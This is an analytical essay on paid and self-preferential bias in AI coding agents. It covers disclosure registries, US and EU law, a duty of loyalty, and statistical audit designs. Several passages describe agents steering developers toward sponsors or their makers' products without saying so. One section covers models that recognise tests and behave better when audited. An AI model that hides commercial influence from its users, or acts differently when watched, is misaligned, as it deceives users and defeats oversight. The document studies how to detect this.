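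The main weakness is that the centres chose their own rules. A hospital that bans sales visits may also be telling its doctors to prescribe generics, and its doctors may already be more sceptical of marketing. Even following the same doctors over time would not separate the effect of the ban from the effects of other measures the hospital introduced with it.

Evidence from state laws also favours bans. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by King and Bearman that found gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. They also cite a study that found disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had a negligible effect on brand-name prescribing. Those laws were weak, since neither state published the raw data.

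### The case for each remedy

Disclosure allows useful contact between doctors and companies to continue. A doctor can still advise a company on a new device or hear about a new drug at a conference. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a study in which news of a new drug's harmful side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties, so a ban on all contact could do patients some harm. Disclosure is also fairly cheap. Cheng and colleagues cite a CMS estimate that companies spend $180 million a year complying with the national law, equal to about 5 percent of their general payments in 2025.

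Supporters of restricting payments argue that disclosure has changed too little. *The Continuing Influence of Industry Payments to U.S. Physicians* (2024), in Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, argues that publishing the payments has not deterred them or ended their influence. It supports further legal limits if the profession won't set higher standards itself. Chao and Larkin similarly suggest that only an outright ban might affect the doctors who took the most.

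Doctors may lose little information under a ban. Chao and Larkin found that a law discouraging sales visits affected prescribing of drugs in their first year on the market less than prescribing of older drugs. If the visits mainly informed doctors, the law should have reduced prescribing of new drugs most, because doctors know least about those. Agha and Zeltzer found that payments didn't improve doctors' choice of patients, which also suggests that doctors would lose little useful information.

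On this evidence, bans seem to work better than disclosure for meals and gifts, though this is less certain because the bans weren't assigned at random. Disclosure is still worth having alongside a ban, because without records it would be hard to check whether companies were obeying the ban or had moved their money to something it didn't cover. The lasting effect was weaker in states with more searches for Practice Fusion, which suggests that publicity about a specific scandal may also do more than a database.

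Disclosure and gift bans both depend on covering the right recipients. Open Payments covers payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals, so Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion, a software company, would not have appeared in it. A hospital's ban on lunches and sales visits would not have stopped the alert Purdue paid for either.

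## What a disclosure registry for coding assistants would record

A registry for coding assistants would have to list deals with the companies that make and configure the assistants, since a sponsor who wants to change the default has to go through them. It would also need to cover plugin directories and MCP servers, whose text an agent reads while it works. Few patients used Open Payments, so few developers would probably use the registry. Its readers would mostly be researchers, journalists and rival vendors who want to know whether an assistant's choices changed after a deal.

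### A specimen entry

Suppose that Larkpost, an invented email service, pays Brightmoor, an invented company with a coding agent, for favourable treatment. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payer | Larkpost |
| Recipient | Brightmoor, maker of the agent Brightmoor Code |
| Product and category | Larkpost Send; sending email from an application |
| Value | $250,000–$500,000 in cash; free email service worth about $40,000; no equity |
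| Signed | March 2, 2026 |
| Took effect | April 14, 2026 |
| Ends | April 13, 2027 |
| Channels affected | System prompt; ranking in the plugin directory |
| Channels not affected | Training data; tool results |

The dates and the category are the most useful fields. If the entry said only "2026", a rise in Larkpost's pick rate in February would look like an effect of a deal that began in April. The signing date alone would also be misleading, because nothing changed for users until six weeks later. When a sponsor pays for training examples, the relevant date is the release of the first model trained on them, and the entry should name that model.

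Outsiders need the product category to know which requests to send. A large cloud provider competes in dozens of categories, so if an entry gave only its name, researchers would have to test them all. If they tested 20 categories at the usual 5 percent significance level, they would expect one apparent change by chance alone. Knowing the category also lets researchers use tasks the deal should not affect, such as taking payments, as a comparison. The entry has to describe the kind of product as well as the brand, because a sponsor with most of a market can gain without being named, as Purdue did from Practice Fusion's menu.

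The channel through which a sponsor influences an assistant determines who is exposed. Brightmoor's system prompt reaches people who use its agent, but not businesses that connect to the same model with their own instructions. Sponsored training examples would reach both groups. A paid placement in a tool's results affects only agents connected to that tool.

The registry probably needs only a range for the amount paid, because in the flight-booking experiment the mention of a sponsor seemed to influence models more than the size of the commission. Equity needs its own field because it has no natural end date. If Larkpost paid in shares, Brightmoor would have a reason to favour Larkpost for as long as it held the shares.

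Entries would also have to appear quickly. A lunch bought for a doctor can take seventeen months to appear in Open Payments. After a delay that long, Brightmoor might have withdrawn the model that the deal affected, and nobody outside the company could test it. Companies without deals should have to file a statement saying so. Otherwise a missing entry could mean either that a company had no deals or that it had not reported them.

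### US rules on endorsements and paid rankings

US law already restricts some of the deals that such a registry would list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in most industries, and its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how it applies that power to recommendations. The guides only interpret the law, so the FTC would still have to show deception in each case.

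One example in the FTC's guides is a website that ranks wireless headphones and lets manufacturers pay for higher positions. The FTC considers this deceptive even if the site discloses the payments, because the payments determine the ranking. The manufacturer may be liable too. If the site doesn't sell positions and only earns affiliate commissions, a clear disclosure is enough.

Developers presumably take a coding agent's choice as a judgement about what suits the project, so an agent that chose Larkpost because Larkpost had paid would resemble the site that sells positions. Brightmoor's own registry entry could then be evidence against it. So unless a new law made reported deals legal, a registry would probably contain more partnerships, free credits and shareholdings than outright purchases of a default.

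Under the guides, free products and early access can also count as connections that an endorser has to disclose, whether or not the giver asked for an endorsement. The guides apply less clearly to self-preference, where a coding agent favors its maker's own products. The FTC calls it deceptive for a trampoline maker to run a review site that appears independent, but users know which company made their coding agent. They may not know which other products that company owns, such as Bun in Anthropic's case.

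The rule is less clear when an agent installs a service without comment. According to the guides, if a game's developer pays a student to play the game on a live stream, the student is endorsing it even without recommending it, because visible enjoyment implies a recommendation. But a tennis player who wears a sponsor's logo on a talk show doesn't need to disclose the contract, because the player makes no claim about the clothes. A line of code that imports Larkpost's package could resemble either case, and no court seems to have decided the question.

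Where the FTC does require disclosure, a registry would not meet the requirement, because the disclosure has to be difficult to miss. Under the guides, a note on an influencer's profile page or behind a link labelled "more" is not enough. Brightmoor would have to tell the developer at the time of the recommendation.

### European rules on advertising and ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for the largest. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Verfassungsblog's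 *Searching for Answers* (2026) gives 120.4 million users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold, and describes the legal question as whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine.

Article 39 of the DSA requires these very large services to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. Each entry includes the advertisement's content, the advertiser, whoever paid for it, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Entries must stay available for a year after the advertisement last appeared. The archive is the closest existing model for a registry, although it omits the price. Article 26 requires each advertisement to carry a label naming the advertiser and explaining why the user is seeing it, but this rule applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines separately from search engines.

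Neither article would be likely to reveal the Larkpost deal. Both deal with advertisements that a service is paid to display, and a system prompt instruction that changes which package an agent installs is hard to describe as one. The designation also concerns ChatGPT, and an agent that edits files on a developer's computer doesn't look much like a search engine. OpenAI's Dots are harder to classify because they are part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions only over the coming months.

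Separate EU rules cover paid ranking. Consumer law requires companies to disclose when someone has paid for a higher position in search results. A 2019 regulation, which the Commission proposed to repeal in November 2025, requires marketplaces and search engines to explain how payment affects ranking and how they treat their own products. But these rules mainly protect consumers and the businesses that sell to them. A developer choosing a database for an employer is not a consumer, so the rules probably don't cover most coding work.

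The Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further and forbids the largest technology companies from ranking their own products above similar ones from rivals. Its definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and applies even when the user sees only one result, which fits a coding agent well. But the ban covers only services that the Commission has designated under the DMA. As Search Engine Journal points out, ChatGPT's designation under the DSA doesn't count because the two laws are separate. A July 2026 decision under the DMA lets the makers of some chatbots obtain Google's search data but doesn't require them to treat other companies' products equally.

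### Kickback laws

The Anti-Kickback Statute, which prosecutors used against Practice Fusion, is stricter than any of these rules. It covers benefits in cash or in kind, and both the payer and the recipient can be guilty. It would still apply if an AI assistant replaced the pain alert and recommended a sponsor's drug to doctors with Medicare patients. But it applies only to health care, so it would not cover Larkpost's payment.

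Other laws come a little closer to covering coding assistants. A federal law bans kickbacks in government contracting, and many US states have commercial bribery laws, which forbid secretly paying someone's employee or agent to influence how they handle that person's business. A coding agent handles its user's business, but whether its maker is legally the user's agent seems untested.

### Bills before Congress in 2026

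The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would cover much more of how an assistant works. *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from the office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, announced the bill on August 25 and cited an experiment in which models favoured sponsored flights. The bill would require a company to tell users when a commercial arrangement influenced an answer, including by causing a brand to be left out. The company would also have to disclose when a third party had provided or funded the system prompt, the reference material or the fine-tuning data (examples for extra training) behind the answer. Users could ask during a conversation whether any response was subject to such an arrangement. People harmed by a violation could sue for their losses or for up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater.

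The bill would require each company to keep a registry of third-party arrangements and update it in real time. But the registry would be internal. The FTC might obtain it in an investigation, while outside researchers would not have the dates of the arrangements.

The bill's other limits also matter for coding. It applies only to companies that offer a tool for consumer-facing use to more than 50,000 people a month, so agents sold only to businesses could be exempt, as could most small MCP servers. It also excludes self-preference, because it concerns deals with third parties. The rule on fine-tuning data, by contrast, is too broad. Every answer from a model depends on all of its training, so a single sponsored data set could require a disclosure on every answer, and users would soon stop reading the disclosures.

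Magaziner's bill went to committee when it was introduced, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Most of the other federal activity concerns children. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) describes a bill that would ban advertising to minors through chatbots. The committee removed individuals' right to sue from that bill. The CHATBOT Act, which four senators introduced in April, could require changes to advertising systems as well as parental controls, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026). States may act sooner. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and tracks advertising restrictions as a separate category. Magaziner's bill would leave stricter state laws in force.

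### A label on each paid tool result

A registry can list contracts but not every affiliate link an MCP server returns, because the links change with each query. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a machine-readable label for these links. Each paid item in the structured part of a tool's result would carry a flag marking it as sponsored, the advertiser's name, the reason it was selected, the commercial relationship and the true destination of its link. The program the developer uses would show these fields beside the item, whatever the model wrote in its answer.

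The best time for a coding agent to show the label might be when it asks permission to install something. Suppose an agent searches a directory for email services and finds five, with Larkpost listed first because it paid for the position. When the agent asks the developer to approve installing Larkpost, it could disclose that payment. An agent that installs packages without asking would need to record the label somewhere else, such as in the description of the change.

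The label has to reach every server operator because no smaller group could apply it for them. On much of the web, an advertising network or search engine can label every advertisement it places. MCP server operators seem to place most advertisements themselves, so a standard adopted only by the networks would miss most servers. A label defined in the protocol could reach every operator, because every server already uses it.

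Some evidence suggests that a fixed format helps. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for five kinds of disclosure in advertisements. Those labelled in structured fields had three on average, compared with 1.2 for those labelled in ordinary text. Part of the difference is automatic, because a structured field separates the advertisement from the unpaid results by design.

The labels depend on operators' honesty, because each operator fills in its own. In Wang's experiment, a "Sponsored" label made most models less likely to choose a tool, so an operator who labels honestly may lose business to one who doesn't. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that directories and users' programs compare the labels with the links. This would catch some omissions, since 41.7 percent of the links contained a visible affiliate code, but it would miss an operator who took money to move a product up the list and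 returned an ordinary link.

A label also needs a separate item to attach to. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, designed a system in which the model writes an answer without advertising, and the platform then inserts finished advertisements between passages and can mark each one. But when a coding assistant builds an application with a sponsor's email service, the service is part of the answer, and there is no unsponsored version beside it. Labels therefore suit tool results and plugin rankings better than preferences built into a model.

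### Objections to a registry

Companies would object that contracts are trade secrets, but an entry like Larkpost's doesn't need the contract's text, the technical details or an exact price. Under the FTC's guides, a disclosure doesn't have to give every detail if it makes the nature of the connection clear. A stronger objection is that if vendors could see what their rivals had paid, some might conclude that they had to pay too, much as drug companies may have used Open Payments to decide which doctors to court. Publishing ranges instead of exact amounts would reduce this risk but not remove it.

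The cost to small vendors depends on who has to report. Open Payments requires the companies that pay to report. For coding assistants, it would be cheaper to require the recipients to report, because thousands of vendors might want to influence an assistant but only a handful of companies make the leading ones. A five-person email company would then have nothing to file. Small server operators are recipients too, so they would still have to disclose, but most could use the label instead of filing reports. A minimum value would spare them trivial entries, but it would have to apply to the yearly total so that a sponsor couldn't avoid disclosure by splitting one large payment into many small ones.

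Deals that involve no money are harder to cover, such as when a vendor offers free computing, early access to a product, useful data or joint marketing. Magaziner's bill includes data and preferential access in its definition of a commercial arrangement, but only if the exchange "influences the content of an AI-generated response". That lets a company leave out a deal because it believes, or claims to believe, that the deal had no influence. OpenAI already says that its advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers. A better rule would cover any substantial benefit from a company whose products the assistant can recommend. Outsiders could then test whether the benefit had any effect, as they do with the lunches drug companies buy for doctors.

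Such a broad rule would also cover ordinary business. AI companies buy computing from the same cloud providers that their assistants recommend, and some of those providers own shares in the AI companies. Listing every purchase would make suspicious deals hard to find among thousands of routine ones. Shareholdings, unusual discounts and anything tied to the assistant's behaviour seem worth reporting, while purchases at normal prices could be left out. Companies would argue about which discounts are unusual, and some in-kind deals would go unreported however the rule was written.

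A registry would also miss bias that nobody paid for. An assistant may favor a tool because it is common in the training data, or a cloud service because the assistant's maker owns it, and neither involves a contract to report. Recording ownership would help with the cloud service, because the date of an acquisition is as useful to researchers as the date of a payment. For popular tools, the registry could at most show that there was no declared deal behind an assistant's strong preference, and a poor default would still harm developers.

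### A duty of loyalty to the user

The alternative is to make the conflict of interest itself the offence. Lange argues that a company takes on a duty of loyalty when it designs an assistant to act for users and invites them to rely on it. The company must then eliminate any conflict of interest it can and neutralise the rest, so that they don't affect its judgement. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

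The duty is simple to apply to Larkpost, because Brightmoor can refuse the money. Ownership is more difficult. Anthropic can't stop having an interest in Bun unless it sells it, so it would have to keep that interest from influencing decisions about what Claude Code recommends. Lange proposes four measures for doing this at companies that want to keep users engaged: separating the staff who pursue commercial targets from those who decide how the assistant behaves, having training and evaluation independently reviewed, recording the reasons for each decision, and making identifiable people accountable for it. These measures suit sponsors and acquisitions at least as well.

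A duty of loyalty would cover in-kind deals and self-preference without a precise definition of payment, and it wouldn't depend on developers reading a disclosure. It could also forbid deals that do no harm. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which she profits breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. On that view, Brightmoor would be in breach even if Larkpost were the best email service available. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, by contrast, a moderate commission can sometimes improve the outcome for customers.

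A strict duty could also hurt users if it extended to ordinary advertising. In a model by Ji and colleagues, advertising pays for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, and a moderate limit on advertising can leave users better off overall than either a ban or no limit. The model assumes a monopoly. It also assumes that advertising makes the service somewhat less useful, which fits a banner better than a sponsored database that stays in a project for years. The model therefore gives a reason to tolerate labelled advertisements on free plans, but little reason to accept hidden defaults.

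The duty may not apply to every coding agent. Lange includes productivity tools that people use regularly, and thinks a general-purpose assistant qualifies once someone has used it for months with custom instructions. A developer who opens an agent once to fix a bug has a weaker claim, and a large company with its own lawyers may be able to protect itself by contract. Some legal scholars regard such duties as default contract terms, which would let a maker exclude them in its terms of use. Lange takes no side on this, but cites legal doctrine that a company that has undertaken to act for its users can be bound even if the contract denies it.

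Lange discusses Khan and Pozen's criticism of similar proposals. They doubt that such duties can be enforced across a service with a vast number of users, and fear that the duties could displace stronger regulation. Lange answers by limiting the duty to assistants that users come to rely on, and by presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition law. This addresses the concern about displacing regulation better than the concern about enforcement. A user can't see why an agent chose Larkpost, and a company that had broken its duty would have little reason to admit it. A court would need the company's own records, or evidence that the agent's choices had changed when the company received the money.

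## Audits that could detect paid influence

When Claude Code had to add email to an application, it chose Resend in 64 of 102 runs, or 63 percent. To judge whether that figure is too high, an auditor would need to know how often the agent would have chosen Resend without any commercial interest, which nobody can observe directly. Resend may be the best service for a small web application, or it may be common in the training data, but a payment could produce the same result. Neither an equal split among the services nor their market shares would be a good benchmark.

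An audit has to compare the agent's choices with another set. These can be the same agent's choices in earlier months or just before a deal, the choices of other companies' agents, or those of the same model without the sponsor's influence.

### Neutral requests, repeated over time

In the simplest audit, researchers send an agent the same requests every week and record which products it chooses. The requests must describe what the software should do without naming a product. In Lulla and Zhang's method for writing them, one researcher drafts each task, and colleagues who had no part in the draft flag any wording that names a library or hints at one. They revise the tasks until two rounds in a row produce no flags. Each run starts in a fresh container, a sealed copy of the same computer setup, so that a package left over from one run can't influence the next. The researchers also record the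 exact version of the model.

The auditor then has to measure how much the choices vary when nothing has changed. To test this for advertising on MCP servers, Pouryousef and colleagues sent each tool the same four queries in five rounds, fifteen minutes apart, and the advertisements hardly changed. Coding agents are less stable, so Lulla and Zhang will run one project five times before their main study. They will rely on single runs only if all five runs match on whether to use a library in at least 80 percent of the combinations of task, agent and language. This test is strict, because an agent that makes the same decision 95 percent of the time would do so in all five runs only about 77 percent of the time.

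A weekly record of an agent's choices can show that they changed and roughly when, but not why. Claude Code's switch from Prisma to Drizzle would have appeared in such a record as a large change, and there is no sign that anyone paid for it. The record is still worth keeping, because nobody can create it after the company withdraws the model. Amplifying comes closest to keeping one, with a dozen publications on agents' choices, but it has often changed the set of tasks.

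### How many runs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to compare two pick rates, p₁ before some date and p₂ after it. Let p̄ be their average. If all runs are independent, the number needed in each arm, meaning on each side of the date, is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 30 to 60 percent, p̄ is 0.45 and the formula gives 3.78/0.09, or 42 runs in each arm. Detecting a smaller change takes far more runs because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

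| Rise from a base of 30 percent | Runs per arm if all are independent | Runs per arm with 20 runs of each prompt and ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 42 | 280 |
| 5 points | 1,380 | 9,200 |
| 1.44 points | 16,100 | 108,000 |

The top and bottom rows match the two examples in the adoption model. A strong paid default would be easy to detect, but an effect as small as that of payments on doctors would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

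The last column is there because repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. Suppose the auditor writes five prompts, and the agent always chooses Larkpost, the invented email service, for two of them and never for the other three. The measured pick rate will be 40 percent after five runs of each prompt and still 40 percent after five thousand. The extra runs add nothing to what the auditor knows about other ways of asking for email. Statisticians describe this with ρ, the share of the variation in choices that lies between prompts rather than between runs of the same prompt. With m runs of each prompt, the number needed grows by a factor of

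1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 runs and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. An auditor would have to estimate the actual ρ from a pilot.

Writing more prompts is usually better than running each one more often. Using the same prompts in both arms also helps, because lasting differences between prompts then cancel out, though the deal may still change the answers to some prompts more than others. Zhang and colleagues ran each of their prompts for new code 20 times, but resampled individual responses in their statistical tests. This treats repeated answers to the same prompt as independent and probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Resampling whole prompts would avoid this.

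Audits can be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues collected 610,715 responses for a little over $5,000, or about a cent each. Auditing an agent that installs packages and tests its work costs more. At a dollar a run, the 84 runs that could reveal a 30-point rise would cost $84, while the 1.44-point test would cost $32,200 even if every run were independent.

### Before and after a deal

Suppose a registry shows that Larkpost's deal with Brightmoor, the invented maker of a coding agent, took effect on April 14. An auditor with a weekly record of the agent's picks can run an event study, comparing Larkpost's pick rate for email before and after that date. For comparison, the auditor tracks one product in each of 19 categories that the deal doesn't cover, such as payments and hosting, choosing the product whose pick rate was closest to Larkpost's at the start. If Larkpost rises from 30 to 45 percent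 while the other products rise by 2 points on average, the difference-in-differences is 13 points.

The unrelated categories also show how large a change is normal. If the deal had no effect and email is no more volatile than the other categories, each of the 20 categories is equally likely to show the largest rise, so email has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first by luck. This matches the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The test does not require the runs to be independent.

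The auditor should send the same requests to other companies' agents. If Larkpost launched a generous free plan in the same week, every agent that searches the web might choose it more often. If only Brightmoor's agent does, that suggests Brightmoor changed something. Even then, the partnership may have led Larkpost to write a better plugin, which would make the agent's choice reasonable. Companies may also prefer to sign deals with makers of products whose use is already rising, much as drug companies court heavy prescribers, so the auditor has to check whether the rise began before the deal.

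Model updates are the biggest complication. If Brightmoor releases a new model in the same week, the comparison with other categories removes a general shift in the agent's behaviour, but not the new model's own liking for Larkpost. The best solution is to test both models with both sets of instructions. Suppose the results are these:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 41% |
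| New model | 38% | 50% |

The new instructions add 11 or 12 points, and the new model adds 8 or 9. Outsiders can run this test only if the maker keeps the old model available and lets them set the system prompt. The test also doesn't help much if Larkpost paid for training examples, because the new model will differ from the old one in many other ways.

### Agents that treat auditors differently

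An agent might behave better when it recognises a test. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Claude models suspected that a news story was a test, usually because the events were too recent for the model to know about. At the four companies whose models favoured their makers, the newest and most capable models showed the least favouritism. That could be real progress, or those models may be better at recognising tests. A company could also cheat by sending unsponsored answers to accounts it knows belong to auditors.

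Tests should look like ordinary work, because a nearly empty project with a request to add email is easy to recognise as a test. An auditor could use ordinary paid accounts and replay requests from real sessions, such as those developers published through *SWE-chat*. The auditor could also compare the results with the packages the agent adds to public projects. A large gap would be a warning sign, although developers' own preferences also affect what ends up in public code.

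Answers may also depend on who is asking. Coding agents chose more Chinese vendors when the request was in Chinese, and booking assistants recommended sponsored flights more often to richer users. A sponsor might pay to reach only large companies. Suppose a deal raises the pick rate by 30 percentage points, but only for a tenth of users. The rise across all users is 3 points, and an auditor with a random mix of accounts would need about 3,760 runs per arm instead of 42. Creating accounts that differ in one respect, such as company size, and testing each group separately would take fewer runs. Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold for each.

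### A grid of agents and owners

Self-preference has no start date to study unless the company bought the product. Auditors can look for it by giving several companies' agents the same tasks and arranging the results in a grid, with agents as rows and products as columns. In simplified form, the pick rate of agent i for product j is

P(i,j) = α(i) + β(j) + θ(i)·own(i,j) + error.

Here α(i) is the agent's general readiness to use outside products instead of writing its own code, and β(j) is the product's general appeal. The term own(i,j) is 1 if the agent's maker owns the product and 0 otherwise, so θ(i) measures self-preference.

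Comparing two agents isn't enough to estimate how strongly each prefers its own company's products. Claude Code chose Anthropic's Bun 50 points more often than Codex did, and Codex chose OpenAI's Statsig 27 points more often than Claude Code did. In this model, the total of 77 points is the sum of both agents' self-preference, and either agent could account for all of it. Adding a third agent, from a company with no stake in either product, makes it possible to estimate the two self-preferences separately.

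Finke and Casper's study of negative news is a good template for an audit's statistics. They registered their hypotheses and methods before running the tests. In an audit of code, this would stop the auditor from trying fifty products and publishing only the most damaging result. They also compared each estimate with the results of a million random shuffles of the data, and used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing seven companies. An audit of code would be easier to score, because a program can read most of an agent's choices from the project's list of packages, whereas Finke and Casper needed AI judges to score how favourable an answer was.

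The grid can show that an agent favours its maker's products more than other agents do, but not why. With a registry of declared deals, auditors could use the same grid to check whether agents favour sponsors' products. They would mark each agent and product linked by a deal, instead of those with the same owner.

### What inside access adds

An auditor can measure the sponsor effect itself in a closed model only with the maker's cooperation. The auditor would ask for every version of the system prompt, with dates, and the source of each set of training data, then search the prompts and data for text that favours a product or type of product. The tests would then be repeated without that text. If the text was in the training data, the maker would have to train a second copy of the model without it. The change in pick rate is the size of the effect. The auditor would then check contracts and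 emails to find out whether anyone had paid for it. The emails are needed because a contract may not reveal the purpose of a payment. Practice Fusion's contract with Purdue, for example, stated that the project would not promote any Purdue product.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much inside access matters. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying each one's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access was decisive, however, in detecting a developer who had secretly substituted the model's answer to a different question.

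By analogy, an auditor who only wants to measure a pick rate mostly needs more runs, while one who suspects that Brightmoor is giving auditors special answers needs to see inside the model. The analogy is loose because both experiments used small classifiers rather than coding agents. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game with a language model, in which a team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training data discovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not.

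Access to a model's internals might also reveal a trained preference that rarely shows in ordinary answers. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes how strongly a concept is active inside a model and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The method often revealed substantial bias where tests of inputs and outputs showed little. A similar test could make the concept of a sponsor more active inside a coding model and check whether its recommendations change, but it would not show who had introduced the preference.

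An auditor who finds evidence inside a company may not be able to publish it. The nonprofit evaluator METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions.

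### Who could run the audits

Academic groups can already run every audit that doesn't require inside access. They have published most of the careful studies of models' choices, and they have nothing to sell to vendors. But keeping a weekly record takes years of steady funding, and universities mostly reward new findings rather than repeating the same test.

Package registries hold data that could show whether a change in an agent's choices reached real projects. npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, publish download counts, and their private logs might help separate new installations from automatic rebuilds. GitHub owns npm and sells Copilot, so there is a conflict of interest here too. It would be safer for registries to publish more detailed download totals than to audit the agents.

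Regulators have the strongest powers to detect paid influence but the least experience with it. The US Federal Trade Commission can demand internal documents when it investigates a company. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year, and this will apply to ChatGPT now that the European Commission has designated it as one of them. But the audit checks compliance with the act, whose advertising rules probably don't cover a paid default in code. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 Illinois law that also requires yearly third-party audits of large AI developers, but that law covers catastrophic risk. A regulator would need a reason to open an investigation, and an event study by an academic group could provide it.

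### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The first assessments by outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI were short. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating a security incident. Both companies announced larger programmes in the autumn. None of the published assignments includes testing for commercial bias.

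Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will try to provoke bad behaviour in models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended.

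OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the developer wanted). Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar list of subjects for such assessments, which does not include commercial bias.

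Some of this work might detect paid influence. A model that hid a sponsor from its user would be deceptive, so Transluce could ask whether OpenAI's tests for deception include such a case. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research will see selected training data and records of changes to training, which might include examples a sponsor paid for. But these assessors are mainly looking for models that work against their developers, so a coding agent that favoured a sponsor on its developer's instructions could pass.

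Assessors could cover commercial bias without a new kind of assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's claims about safety. They could check Anthropic's promise about product placements and OpenAI's promise of independent answers in the same way.

Publishing the result would be harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI ask for non-public information to be removed, which would normally include a contract with a vendor. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm a secret deal, Apollo Research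 could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Payment could bias assessors as well as the advisers they might investigate, because an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power and approves the staff.

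### Remedies in the product

If an audit finds a bias caused by a sponsored line in the system prompt, the maker can delete the line in minutes. A trained preference takes longer to remove, and some biases will go undetected. It is therefore also useful to change the product in ways that protect developers from any biased choice.

An agent could show two or three alternatives before it installs a service, with prices and a reason for its recommendation. In the flight-booking experiment, asking for a neutral comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, but showing coding agents documented alternatives did not reliably remove their preference for their makers' services. The order of the options also matters, so the developer's software should shuffle them instead of leaving the order to the model. Developers will soon stop reading comparisons if they get one for every small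 library. The comparison is most useful the first time a project needs a database or an email service, because that choice tends to carry over into later files.

A narrower rule would make the agent ask before it adds anything that can lead to a bill. The request could state the price after the free plan ends and any declared deal between the vendor and the agent's maker. Lulla and Zhang will test whether Claude Code and Codex pause to ask about a library when their approval controls are on. Having the software around the model enforce the pause would be safer, because the model may fail to ask. That software could use a list of packages that connect to paid services, but the list would miss an agent that calls a paid service directly over the internet without installing a package.

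Teams can also set their own rules on dependencies. Lulla and Zhang will compare a list of approved libraries with a list of forbidden ones, both drawn from the five most-downloaded packages for each task. A list based on downloads would keep out an obscure sponsor's product, but it would also protect products that are already popular, including any that became popular through an earlier deal. A team can avoid this by writing its own list. An automatic check that rejects any change with an unapproved package is more reliable than an instruction, which the agent might ignore.

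The agent's own account of its work could also help, if it is complete. Lulla and Zhang will measure completeness as coverage, the share of newly added libraries that the agent names in its reply. An agent that adds five libraries and names four of them has a coverage of 0.8. They will also count libraries that the agent names but did not use.

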